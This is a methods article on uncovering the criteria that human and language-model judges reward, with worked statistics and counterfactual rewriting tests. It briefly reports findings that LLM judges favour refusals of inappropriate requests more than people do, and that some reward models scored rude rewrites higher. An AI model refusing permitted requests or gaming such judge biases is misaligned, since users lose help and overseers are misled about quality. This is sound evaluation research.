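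The losing answers made the environment their main subject when the users hadn't asked about it. This fits how the dataset was built, since a model instructed to write answers with diverse values will tend to write one environmentalist answer whatever the question. A better criterion might be "brings up sustainability when the user has not asked about it".

Another feature in the same dataset supports the same interpretation. Answers that gave concrete suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or systemic critique had a win rate 36 points higher. Many of the sustainability answers probably lacked that property. Because each regression includes only one feature and length, the estimated effect of sustainability also includes the effects of anything else that usually comes with it. Real dislike of sustainability may still play a part, since the effect varied significantly with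 the annotators' politics.

One remedy is to run the regression separately for prompts where the environment is relevant and prompts where it isn't. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds this kind of conditioning into HypotheSAEs. The researcher has to suspect which grouping matters, and reading twenty pairs is a quick way to get an idea of that.

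### Three language model judges

Wedgwood and colleagues applied the same method to language model judges. They combined 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They could train one sparse autoencoder on all the pairs because the judges, unlike the human annotators, were the same across datasets.

They compared five ways of getting 32 features. Three use only the differences between answer embeddings. One of them trains a sparse autoencoder with 128 features and picks 32 with the lasso, a regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. The other two methods, which are supervised, first train a neural network to predict the judge's choices, then apply PCA or a sparse autoencoder to its second-to-last layer.

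| Method | Describable features out of 32 | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Sparse autoencoder and lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The supervised features predict the judge far better, but hardly any of them can be put into words, probably because the network learns only what helps it predict the winner. If the judge rewards both numbered steps and exact quantities, the network can predict just as well by adding them into one number that means roughly "the judge will like this". When a language model then looks at five extreme pairs, the winners are better in several ways at once, and no single description fits. The plain sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the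 whole difference between the texts, including parts the judge ignores, which favors representing steps and quantities separately.

The table probably makes the trade-off look steeper than it is. The supervised network also takes the prompt as input, which the other methods don't, and it can combine properties nonlinearly. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the gain to nonlinearity, but they didn't test a nonlinear model without the prompt. They also don't say whether the pairs used to train the network were kept out of the final test. If they drew the two random splits separately, about 80% of the test pairs would have been in the network's training data, and the AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84 would be too high.

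The count of 18 also comes from a lenient test. Wedgwood and colleagues tested each description on 100 pairs with large feature values, where the property is easiest to see, and told the annotator to avoid "neither" when possible. Movva and colleagues instead sampled from all pairs with an active feature.

The researchers used the 18 describable features to look for effects that differed between judges and people. Fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing had an effect on the win rate that was about six points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for humans, which agrees with earlier findings that language models rate refusals higher than people do. A less expected difference was that all three judges favoured answers that focus on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over answers that embrace flexibility and uncertainty, while humans leaned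 the other way.

The description of the second finding combines several properties, which is common because each feature represents a contrast between two texts. The researcher should split these properties into separate criteria, such as "names a measurable target" and "appeals to tradition", before going further.

### Compared with asking directly

Movva and colleagues compared the sparse autoencoder with inverse constitutional AI by taking the top ten features or principles from each method on each of five datasets. They regressed the human choices on each list, controlling for length, and counted the entries with a significant effect. A criterion that repeated another was unlikely to count, because all ten entries went into one regression. The sparse autoencoder had 43 significant entries out of 50, and inverse constitutional AI had 28. When both lists went into the same regression, the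 counts fell to 34 and 21.

Inverse constitutional AI missed some large effects, including the preference for headings and lists on Chatbot Arena and the sustainability effect on Community Alignment. Its principles tended to be general, such as answering the question with specifics. But it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with eight significant entries in the joint regression compared with four for the sparse autoencoder. The comparison may favour the sparse autoencoder, because a language model had to mark the principles on every pair, whereas the features seem to have entered the regression as exact numbers.

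The HypotheSAEs experiments are fairer in this respect, since an annotator marked every method's written hypotheses on new texts. With 20 hypotheses on each of three datasets, 45 of the 60 from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with 20 from HypoGeniC, the method that revises a list on its own errors. Total predictive power differed much less. On pairs of headlines, the AUC was 0.69 for HypotheSAEs and 0.65 for HypoGeniC. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC was slightly ahead, explaining 78% of the variance in ratings against 76%, though some of its best hypotheses there, such as disappointment with the overall experience, nearly restate the rating. HypoGeniC also used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o, which may account for part of the difference.

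The sparse autoencoder is cheaper when there are many texts, because a language model has to describe and check only the selected features, however large the dataset is. On congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs processed 114,000 excerpts in 18 minutes for $1.29, while HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11.02 for 20,000. A researcher can also train the autoencoder on a large pool of unjudged pairs and pay the judge for only some of them.

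The method is best at finding properties that nobody would have thought to ask about. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the answers of different language models and reports hypotheses about garbled special characters and code in backticks. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other tools are better for acting on known ones. For a study of a judge, this suggests using the features to find criteria and then using an annotator or a simple program to measure them.

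Direct prompting is the better choice when pairs are scarce. If four of 32 features are active in each pair, the average feature is nonzero in 12.5% of pairs, so finding 300 pairs on which to test its description means searching about 2,400. For a feature active in only 4% of pairs, it means searching 7,500. Training the autoencoder also requires fitting about 98,000 weights. With 400 judgement pairs and no larger pool of unjudged ones, a language model that reads eight pairs at a time will probably find more candidate criteria than the autoencoder.

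Prompting also works better for anything the embedding leaves out. Movva and colleagues note that embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. An embedding model trained on meaning may barely reflect triple spacing. Since the features come from the answers alone, they can also miss preferences that depend on the question. Adding terms that combine the prompt's embedding with the answer's raised the AUC of a regression on embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674 on HH-RLHF, but the average gain across datasets was under 0.01.

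### Naming first and measuring afterwards

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, keep the embeddings but return to describing the features first. A language model reads pairs of options, without being shown which one was chosen, and gives reasons for choosing each. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as conciseness or emotional depth. A model then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the embedding that best matches the scores. Each direction has a name from the start, so its meaning doesn't have to be guessed afterwards.

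The named dimensions may cover little of how the texts differ. For films, ten dimensions captured 14.6% of the variance between embeddings, almost half of what the best ten directions could capture. For language model answers, 15 dimensions captured 6.2%, about a seventh of what the best 15 directions could. The result for answers probably exaggerates the problem for judgement pairs, because the answers were drawn at random from the whole collection. They usually respond to different prompts, so much of the variance must come from differences in subject.

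Named dimensions can also predict well despite their low coverage. In experiments on films and moral dilemmas, with about 450 people each, models learned each person's preferences from at most 20 choices. Restricting the models to the named dimensions raised accuracy by 6.8 and 8.1 points over the same number of random directions, and did at least as well as restricting them to the principal components. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't run this test on language model answers, but named dimensions seem sensible when there are few judgements and the likely criteria are familiar.

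When the budget allows, it makes sense to run both a sparse autoencoder and a prompted proposer on the same pairs and pool their candidates, since each found significant criteria that the other missed. The pooled candidates will still need rewording. For example, the largest effect on Community Alignment, a 48-point drop in win rate, came from a feature described as "uses narrative prose, not lists". That description concerns nearly the same trait as "gives numbered steps", but it doesn't distinguish numbered steps from bulleted lists.

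## Checking that a criterion predicts new judgements

Suppose a researcher has pooled 100 candidate criteria, merged the duplicates and reworded the rest, for example changing "uses narrative prose, not lists" to "gives numbered steps". Most of these criteria will fit the pairs they came from. The researcher then screens them to find which ones also fit pairs that no proposer has read.

The researcher first fixes the wording of every candidate. An annotator then applies each one to the held-out pairs without seeing the verdicts, so that the researcher can measure its coverage and accuracy. To pass, a candidate must clear a threshold adjusted for the number of candidates, still predict the verdicts after controlling for length and other known properties, and beat a few simple baselines.

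### Freezing the wording

Before opening the held-out data, the researcher writes down the exact text of each criterion, the annotator's prompt and the passing threshold. If "gives numbered steps" does badly on those data and someone changes it to "gives at least three numbered steps", the new version is a new candidate and needs to be tested on fresh pairs, because its author already knows which answers won.

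The wording is therefore worth testing beforehand, on the pairs that the proposer read. *PReMISE* (2026), which treats a judge's rubric as a measuring instrument, has three language models vote on each criterion. They check for vague wording, combined properties, contradictions, unclear scope and anything that the prompt and answer don't show. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends trying at least three paraphrases of the annotator's instructions and reporting how well the marks agree. If "gives numbered steps" and "presents the method as a numbered list" lead to different marks on many pairs, the wording is too loose to freeze.

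### Marking the pairs

The annotator receives the prompt, both texts and one criterion, and answers "first", "second" or "neither". It doesn't see the verdict, but its own opinion about which text is better can still affect its answers, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 language models that scored essays on several traits. After adjustment for the essays' overall quality, scores on different traits still had an average correlation of 0.264, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. Some trained human raters showed almost no halo effect, while others showed about as much as the average model.

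For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language models mark one criterion at a time in its main experiments. With 100 candidates, this takes 100 calls per pair. Marking the criteria in batches first and then individually re-marking those that pass would take fewer calls.

The judge that chose between the texts should not also score them on the criterion. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) studied human raters who both scored texts on separate criteria and chose between them. Raters' own scores disagreed with their choices in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, but this rose to 28.8% when other raters' average scores were used instead. Some of the increase may reflect different opinions of the texts, but people probably also adjust their scores to fit their choice. A language model's scores may fit its verdict too closely or hardly at all. *Towards Provably Unbiased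 LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' own scores on the criteria accounted for 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

### A worked example

In this invented example, there are 400 held-out pairs, each with a different prompt. The annotator finds that exactly one text gives numbered steps in 160 of them, so the criterion's coverage is 40%. The text with the steps won 112 times, an accuracy of 70%. If the steps had no connection with the verdict, the expected number of wins would be 80, with a standard deviation of $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{160}\approx 6.3$. The result is

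$$z=\frac{112-80}{\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{160}}\approx 5.06$$

standard deviations above chance. Luck alone would produce a split this lopsided, in either direction, about four times in ten million. With 100 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, so the criterion passes easily.

The 70% may be too low. When the models that Clifford and colleagues tested applied the same principles twice, 80.5% of their votes matched. Random errors in about 11% of votes would explain that figure, and would make a criterion that is really 75% accurate appear about 70% accurate.

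### Allowing for many candidates

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of passing any worthless candidate at or below 5%. That is sensible for a published claim, but it may be too strict for a screen, where passing a worthless candidate wastes only one batch of rewrites.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false candidates among those that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than $0.05k/100$, where $k$ is its rank. That candidate and all those before it pass. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0019 and 0.0060, and the others are much larger. The thresholds for the first five ranks are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025, so four candidates pass, compared with two under Bonferroni.

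A fixed threshold can also be enough for exploration. Zhong and colleagues (2023) had roughly 120 candidates per problem and used a threshold of 0.001, so if all the candidates were worthless, an average of only about 0.12 per problem would pass.

Bonferroni is also too strict when many candidates overlap, because 100 rewordings of ten ideas amount to only about ten independent tests. A permutation test adjusts for this. The researcher flips a coin for each pair, swaps its verdict if the coin lands heads, recalculates all 100 z-scores and records the largest absolute value. After a thousand rounds, the threshold is the value that this maximum exceeded in only 5% of them. For 100 unrelated candidates it will be about 3.5, almost the same as Bonferroni's threshold, but for 100 rewordings of ten ideas it will be closer to 2.8. The annotator's marks don't change, so the test needs no further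 calls to a language model.

### Controlling for length

Answers with numbered steps are often longer, and many judges favour long answers. The researcher therefore divides the 160 pairs by which text is longer.

| Pairs in which one text has steps | Number | Text with steps wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text with steps is longer | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| The text with steps is shorter | 40 | 16 | 40% |
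| All | 160 | 112 | 70% |

Let $S$ be the amount that steps add to a text's log-odds of winning, and $L$ the amount that being longer adds. When the text with steps is also longer, the two effects add up. When it is shorter, they pull in opposite directions:

$$S+L=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=1.39,\qquad S-L=\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}=-0.41$$

Adding the equations and halving gives $S=0.49$, and subtracting them and halving gives $L=0.90$. Between two texts of equal length, the one with steps should therefore win $1/(1+e^{-0.49})$ of the time, or 62%. The standard error of $S$ is

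$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{120(0.8)(0.2)}+\frac{1}{40(0.4)(0.6)}}\approx 0.20$$

so $z=2.48$ and $p=0.013$. The criterion now fails the threshold of 0.0005. With Benjamini–Hochberg, it would pass only if at least 26 of the 100 candidates had p-values of 0.013 or less.

The judge may still favour numbered steps even though the criterion failed the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate at equal length runs from about 53% to 71%, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing. Length explains much of the original 70%, and the remaining effect is too uncertain to justify accepting this criterion from a list of 100 candidates. If the percentages stayed the same, about 790 pairs would bring $z$ up to the threshold, but the criterion would still pass only about half the time. About 315 of those pairs would differ in numbered steps, and 210 such pairs matched for length would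 work as well.

The 240 pairs that don't differ in steps can help estimate $L$. But even if $L$ were known to be exactly 0.90, $z$ would rise only to about 2.6.

The calculation also assumes that steps help equally in longer and shorter texts, and that a difference of five words matters as much as a difference of 200. This table can't test either assumption. If the texts with steps are usually much longer when they are the longer of the pair, but only slightly shorter when they are the shorter, the control removes too little of the effect of length. It is better to control for the actual difference in word count, as Movva and colleagues do.

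Controlling for length can also remove part of the effect of adding steps, because steps often add words and the judge may reward those words. The researcher should therefore report both figures. Answers with steps win 70% of the time, and they would win an estimated 62% of the time against answers of the same length.

### Other known properties

Length is the most obvious control, but the analysis should also include the answer's author. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI's models at a rate 12 points higher than humans did. If those models also number their steps more often than others, numbered steps will predict the verdict partly because they indicate who wrote the answer. In the same study, many of the features from Reddit threads about academic questions were proxies for wordiness and formality. But adding every available control is a mistake, because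 overlapping controls leave too little variation to estimate any one effect.

The topic of the prompt needs different treatment. Both texts in a pair answer the same prompt, so the topic can't favour either one, but it can change whether a property helps or hurts. Suppose answers with steps win 80% of the time on how-to questions and 20% on requests for comfort. With equal numbers of each, the criterion's overall accuracy is 50%, so the screen discards it despite its strong effect on both kinds of prompt.

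*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* tests remedies for this problem on summaries of US bills with planted differences. When the differences reversed direction between two periods, only the method with interaction terms, which let a feature's effect depend on the period, recovered them. In another test, the differences of interest concerned topics that were rare in one of the two collections. Ordinary selection scored 0.230 on F1, a measure of correct recovery that runs from 0 to 1, and random selection scored 0.228. Comparing texts within topics and giving rare topics more weight raised the score to 0.534.

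For judgement pairs, the researcher can choose a few types of prompt in advance and compute a criterion's accuracy separately for each. A criterion restricted to one type, such as "gives numbered steps, on how-to questions", then counts as an additional candidate when correcting for multiple tests.

### Baselines

When the order of the texts is randomised, guessing is right 50% of the time. Always choosing the longer text is a harder baseline to beat. In the example, the longer text won 96 of the 120 pairs in the first row of the table and 24 of the 40 in the second, so this rule is right on 75% of the 160 pairs. Always choosing the text with steps is right on 70%.

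Combining the two doesn't change any predictions, because the longer text is still more likely to be preferred in both rows. It changes only the confidence, from 75% in both rows to 80% in one and 60% in the other. Accuracy doesn't reflect this improvement, so researchers should also compare the probabilities that each model gives to the verdicts.

When a language model applies a list of criteria, another baseline is its accuracy without the list. *PReMISE* requires a rubric to improve on that baseline.

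A black-box model fine-tuned on the judge's verdicts gives an idea of how predictable those verdicts are. Suppose length alone predicts 62% of verdicts on new pairs, the criteria and length together predict 68%, and the fine-tuned model predicts 80%. The criteria then close a third of the gap between length and the fine-tuned model. A better model might predict more, so 80% is only an estimate of the maximum.

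The judge's own consistency sets a firmer limit on accuracy. If two runs of the judge agree on 82% of pairs, each run gives the judge's usual verdict about 90% of the time, since $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. No predictor can then predict the verdict correctly much more than 90% of the time, however good its criteria.

### Placebo criteria

Placebo criteria are candidates that a proposer writes from false labels. The researcher flips a coin for each proposal pair to decide which text to call the winner, then runs the usual proposer, which will almost certainly find reasons for the result. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote criteria for either outcome of 10,794 comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). When the researchers sorted all the criteria into two clusters by meaning, the clusters had almost no relation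 to which criteria favoured the human choice. This suggests that reasons for false and real verdicts look much alike, but the test is fairly weak because the clusters may have followed some other distinction, such as content against style.

The annotator then marks the placebo criteria, mixed in with the others, on the held-out pairs, and the researcher compares the marks with the real verdicts. About half the placebo criteria should favour the losing text more often than the winning one, so their average accuracy should be close to 50%. If it is 60%, either the proposer ignored the labels and described good writing in general, or the annotator chose the text it preferred regardless of the criterion.

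Testing an irrelevant criterion helps to tell these apart. "Mentions a day of the week" should apply to very few answers about limescale, so if the annotator picks a text in most pairs, it is basing its choices on something other than the criterion.

Reversed criteria give a more exact check. Suppose "gives clear instructions" has an accuracy of 70% and "gives unclear instructions" has one of 55% on the same pairs. If the annotator applied both faithfully, the two figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to 125%. Let $s$ be the share of pairs in which the annotator follows its own taste, and $t$ how often its taste matches the judge's verdict. The excess over 100% is then

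$$s(2t-1)$$

If the annotator agrees with the judge on 75% of pairs when it has no criterion, $s$ is 0.25/0.5, or one half. Leaving out those votes lowers the criterion's accuracy from 70% to 65%.

Jia and colleagues ran a similar comparison. GPT-4.1 chose the text that the criteria favoured 95.7% of the time when the human had also preferred it, and 89.3% of the time when the human had preferred the other text. The figures for Gemini-2.5-Pro were 95.1% and 83.3%. The same reasoning implies that GPT-4.1 relied on its own preferences in about 15% of cases and Gemini in about 22%. These criteria should have been easy to apply, because GPT-4o had written them for the specific pair. When the researchers replaced some of them with criteria that favoured the opposite choice, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the reversed choices fell to 72.1%. General criteria leave even more room for an annotator's own preferences.

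Researchers have used several related controls. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used shuffled labels and random components to check probes, small classifiers that read a judge's internal activations. Similar controls for written descriptions include Henneking and Beger's list of irrelevant principles and Movva and colleagues' comparison with random inactive features. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with ones that conflicted with the judges' own knowledge, and found that the judges did not reliably grade by the reference they were given. No published trial on judges seems to have used the full placebo yet, in which a proposer writes criteria from shuffled labels.

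### Whether explanations help prediction

A related line of research asks whether a written explanation helps a person or model to predict what another model will do. In experiments by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 18 language models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar case, for example a patient of a different age. They always saw the original question and answer, and made one prediction with the explanation and one without. The measure was

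$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Across the 18 models, it ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, equivalent to gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues also swapped each explanation for one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. In the GPT-5 family, the measure fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across five families, the unrelated models' explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. They take the small remaining advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves, which is plausible. For a study of a judge, the main lesson is that an outside proposer can write explanations that predict nearly as well as the judge's own.

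Explanations can also mislead every reader, and in 5% to 15% of cases all five predictors were wrong after reading one. For example, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 about a car that would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. It chose to keep going, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict answers to follow-up questions. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted better without explanations. The predictors could apparently decline to guess, since the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations on one type of yes-or-no question, below the 50% expected from random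 guessing. Part of the gain may come from more guesses rather than better ones. Reporting a screen's coverage and accuracy separately avoids this ambiguity.

The strongest warning comes from *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), in which language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers. The researchers balanced the test so that half the classifier's outputs were errors, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% with no explanation and no examples, apparently because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations added little. For a set of medical professions, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth", but both led to an average score of 71.2%.

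Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" created a new problem, because the best explanation was then one that revealed the class name without describing how the classifier worked. The equivalent for a judge is the criterion "is the better answer". Researchers should include it as a baseline, because a vague criterion that predicts no better than this baseline probably just restates the verdict.

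Poché and colleagues recommend using several predictors and testing on extra cases that the classifier got wrong. For a judge, these are pairs in which it chose the text that the annotator would reject. If a criterion still predicts the judge's verdicts on those pairs, the annotator's own taste can't explain the correct predictions.

### Looking for evidence against a criterion

An annotator marking a fixed random sample does not choose its pairs, whereas a language model running the study may decide which pairs to examine. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Failing to Falsify* that language models tend to look for evidence that confirms their current guess.

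The task is adapted from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes another three numbers to test. It is then told whether those fit, and has 45 turns to find the rule. In Wason's version, the numbers were 2, 4 and 6, and the rule was any increasing sequence. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tests 8, 10 and 12 will get a yes, as they will for any other numbers that follow their guess. Testing 1, 2 and 3, which fit the rule but not the guess, would show that the guess is too narrow.

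The researchers divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's guess by the number that fitted it. They ran eight models in 11 configurations, since three models could run with or without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thinking first. With the plain prompt, the ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and configurations with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

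Two prompts helped, both taken from research on people. Think-in-Opposites instructs the model to pick a property of its last test and try the opposite. Dual-Goal instructs it to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. The table gives simple averages over the configurations.

| Prompt | Success, with reasoning | Ratio | Success, without reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
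| Plain | 42% | 0.30 | 19% | 0.44 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 | 13% | 0.46 |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average, which matches the configurations with reasoning. Without reasoning, Dual-Goal lowered success. Fine-tuning models on their own Think-in-Opposites transcripts also raised success without the special prompt. The ratio can't fully explain differences in success, since turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33% to 41% while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. These models are fairly old, and newer ones may search better.

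Testing more examples that fit a criterion can refute it if the criterion is broader than the true rule. Suppose the judge rewards numbered steps only in how-to answers. A model that checks numbered answers to other kinds of question will discover this. But if the judge rewards any clear sequence, including "first" and "then", looking only at numbered answers will never reveal that the criterion is too narrow. A model that investigates a criterion should therefore also retrieve pairs in which the text with the property lost, and winning texts that lack it.

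### Common failures

Several failures produce the same respectable accuracy, so each needs its own check.

| Failure | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the wording after seeing the results | Accuracy falls on fresh pairs | Treat the new wording as a new candidate and test it on new data |
| The criterion passed by luck | Its p-value is below 0.05 but above the corrected threshold | Correct for every candidate tested, including discarded ones |
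| The property is too rare | Even perfect agreement with the judge would not pass | Collect pairs that differ on it, or go straight to rewriting |
| Length explains the result | Accuracy drops when the text with the property is shorter | Include word count in the regression and collect pairs of equal length |
| Effects cancel across prompts | Accuracy is near 50% overall but not within each type of prompt | Choose the types in advance and test each one |
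| The annotator votes for the text it likes | A criterion and its reverse both exceed 50%, or an irrelevant criterion has high coverage | Allow "neither", mark one criterion at a time, and try another annotator or a program |
| The criterion restates the verdict | It predicts no better than "is the better answer" | Replace it with a property that a stranger could mark in one text |
| The annotator's marks are unstable | They change between runs or paraphrases | Make the wording more concrete and combine several runs |
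| The judge is inconsistent | Its verdicts change when it sees the same pair again | Estimate the ceiling and compare accuracy with that, not with 100% |
| A model picked evidence that suits the criterion | The examples it retrieved contain few or no counterexamples | Use a random sample and ask for pairs that contradict the criterion |

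## Testing a criterion by rewriting the text

Answers with numbered steps may win more often than chance on held-out pairs, even after the researcher controls for length. They could still be winning because the models that number their steps also differ in some other way. To find out, the researcher takes one answer, changes only whether its steps are numbered, and has the judge score both versions.

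### Wording a criterion for the rewriter

A criterion can predict judgments well and still be useless as an instruction for rewriting. It must be specific enough that two rewriters would make roughly the same edit. A rewriter must also be able to add the property to texts that lack it and remove it from texts that have it. Neither edit should change the rest of the text. He and colleagues therefore ask their proposer for properties that a small edit could add or remove.

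Here are three invented criteria, each with an accuracy of about 70% on new pairs of household answers.

| As screened | Why it can't be tested | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Is well organised | One rewriter might add headings, while another reorders the paragraphs | Puts each action on its own line with a numeral in front |
| Leaves out nothing important | Deleting a fact is easy, but adding one means finding new content | States how long to wait |
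| Recommends a cheap method | Replacing vinegar with a commercial descaler also changes the amounts, times and warnings | Says that the method is cheap |

The experimenter should supply the waiting time, because a rewriter that makes up "ten hours" would also make the answer wrong. The last rewording changes the claim, so even if adding "this costs very little" has no effect on the score, the judge may still prefer cheap methods. The best evidence for that preference will probably remain a regression on natural pairs.

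Some properties don't apply to some texts. When Reber et al. had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewritten question asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". He et al. tell their rewriter to return "null" when no small edit would work. Trying a criterion on twenty texts and counting the nulls is a quick way to check its wording.

### Running the test

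The experimenter collects answers to new prompts, some with the property and some without, and writes an instruction for each direction. One for adding numbered steps might read:

> Put each action on its own numbered line. Keep every fact, amount and warning, and keep the original wording wherever grammar allows. Do not correct mistakes or improve the answer in any other way. If a small edit cannot do this, return "null".

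The ban on corrections comes from Wang and colleagues' prompt, which also includes instructions to preserve length, style and tone. In the method used by He and colleagues, a model first picks out up to five short phrases that show the property, and the rewriter then uses them to guide the rewrite. This raised the average rewrite quality, graded by GPT-5-mini on a ten-point scale, from 7.97 to 9.32 for removals and from 9.38 to 9.60 for additions. Removal is probably harder because a property can appear in several places.

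An annotator should then check that the rewriting changed the property. Wang and colleagues did this for the 17 candidates in their final test. For 16 of them, at least 91.8% of the rewrites had the property. The exception was a compound criterion, using long, multi-sentence bullets instead of short, punchy lines, which 77.3% of the rewrites and 29.7% of the originals met. Because these rates differ by only 47.6 percentage points, the average score difference would capture about half of the property's effect.

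Finally, the judge scores both versions of each answer, and the experimenter averages the differences between the two scores. Every successful rewrite provides an informative pair, so 100 rewritten answers yield close to 100 informative pairs, even if natural pairs rarely differ on the property.

The size of the change matters as well as its direction. He and colleagues count an edit as a success if the score moves in the expected direction by any amount. In one example, they test the criterion "directly answers the question before providing additional context" on the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" The low-scoring answer rambled about cattle biology and suggested that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. In the high-scoring answer, moving the denial to the end lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75. Both edits count as successes, but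 the addition also corrected a muddled answer, so the drop of 1.31 is better evidence about directness than the rise of 2.73.

Adding properties only to low-scoring answers and removing them only from high-scoring ones may also make the test too easy to pass, because almost any tidying can help a bad answer and almost any disturbance can hurt a good one. It is safer to choose the texts without looking at their scores.

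### Fifteen attributes fixed in advance

Jiang and colleagues had used rewriting to explain reward models before these open-ended methods appeared. For each pair, GPT-4o rewrote both answers once per attribute, making the winner worse and the loser better. The researchers then measured each attribute's preference flip rate, which is how often its rewrites reversed the reward model's preference. They compiled their list of fifteen attributes by merging published lists with attributes GPT-4o had suggested after reading the same test pairs.

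The method detected a known difference between three small reward models, only one of which had been trained on a dataset about harmlessness. On that dataset, that model's preference flipped most often when GPT-4o made the winning answer worse on harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity or neutrality.

However, the prompt also told GPT-4o to make the answer better or worse than its rival overall, so a rewrite for "clarity" could improve an answer in several ways at once. The flip rate also depends on how far apart the original scores were. An edit worth 0.6 points reverses a preference when the gap is 0.5 but not when it is 0.7. The average score difference doesn't have this problem.

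Their most useful finding concerned a much narrower property. When asked to make answers less appropriate, GPT-4o often inserted "the hell" into replies such as "What do you mean?" The researchers collected 110 of these pairs and tested five reward models, which scored the rude version higher between 15% and 75% of the time, depending on the model. An average over everything that counts as "appropriateness" could easily have hidden this result.

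### The rewriter changes other things too

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and treats a language model's rewrites as approximations. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining several judges' scores, reuses GPT-4 rewrites meant to add formatting or references and warns that they can also rephrase or expand the answer. The judge responds to these unintended changes as well as the intended ones.

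In an invented case, a kettle answer with numbered steps scores 2.0. The rewriter turns it into running text, and the score falls to 1.1, so the simple estimate of the effect of steps is 0.9. But the rewriter also shortened "equal parts water and white vinegar" to "water and vinegar". The experimenter now asks it to put the numbered steps back. The restored version scores only 1.7, because the rewriter no longer knows the proportions. Both rewritten versions lack them, so comparing these two removes that difference:

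$$1.7-1.1=0.6$$

The other 0.3 came from rewriting.

RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, uses this comparison. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ that has the property and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ one that lacks it. For an answer that originally has the property, the estimate is

$$R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

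and for an answer that originally lacks it,

$$R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

Reber and colleagues average each group separately, then combine the averages in proportion to group size. The separate averages are worth reporting because removing steps from an answer built around them may have a larger effect than adding steps to an answer that reads well without them.

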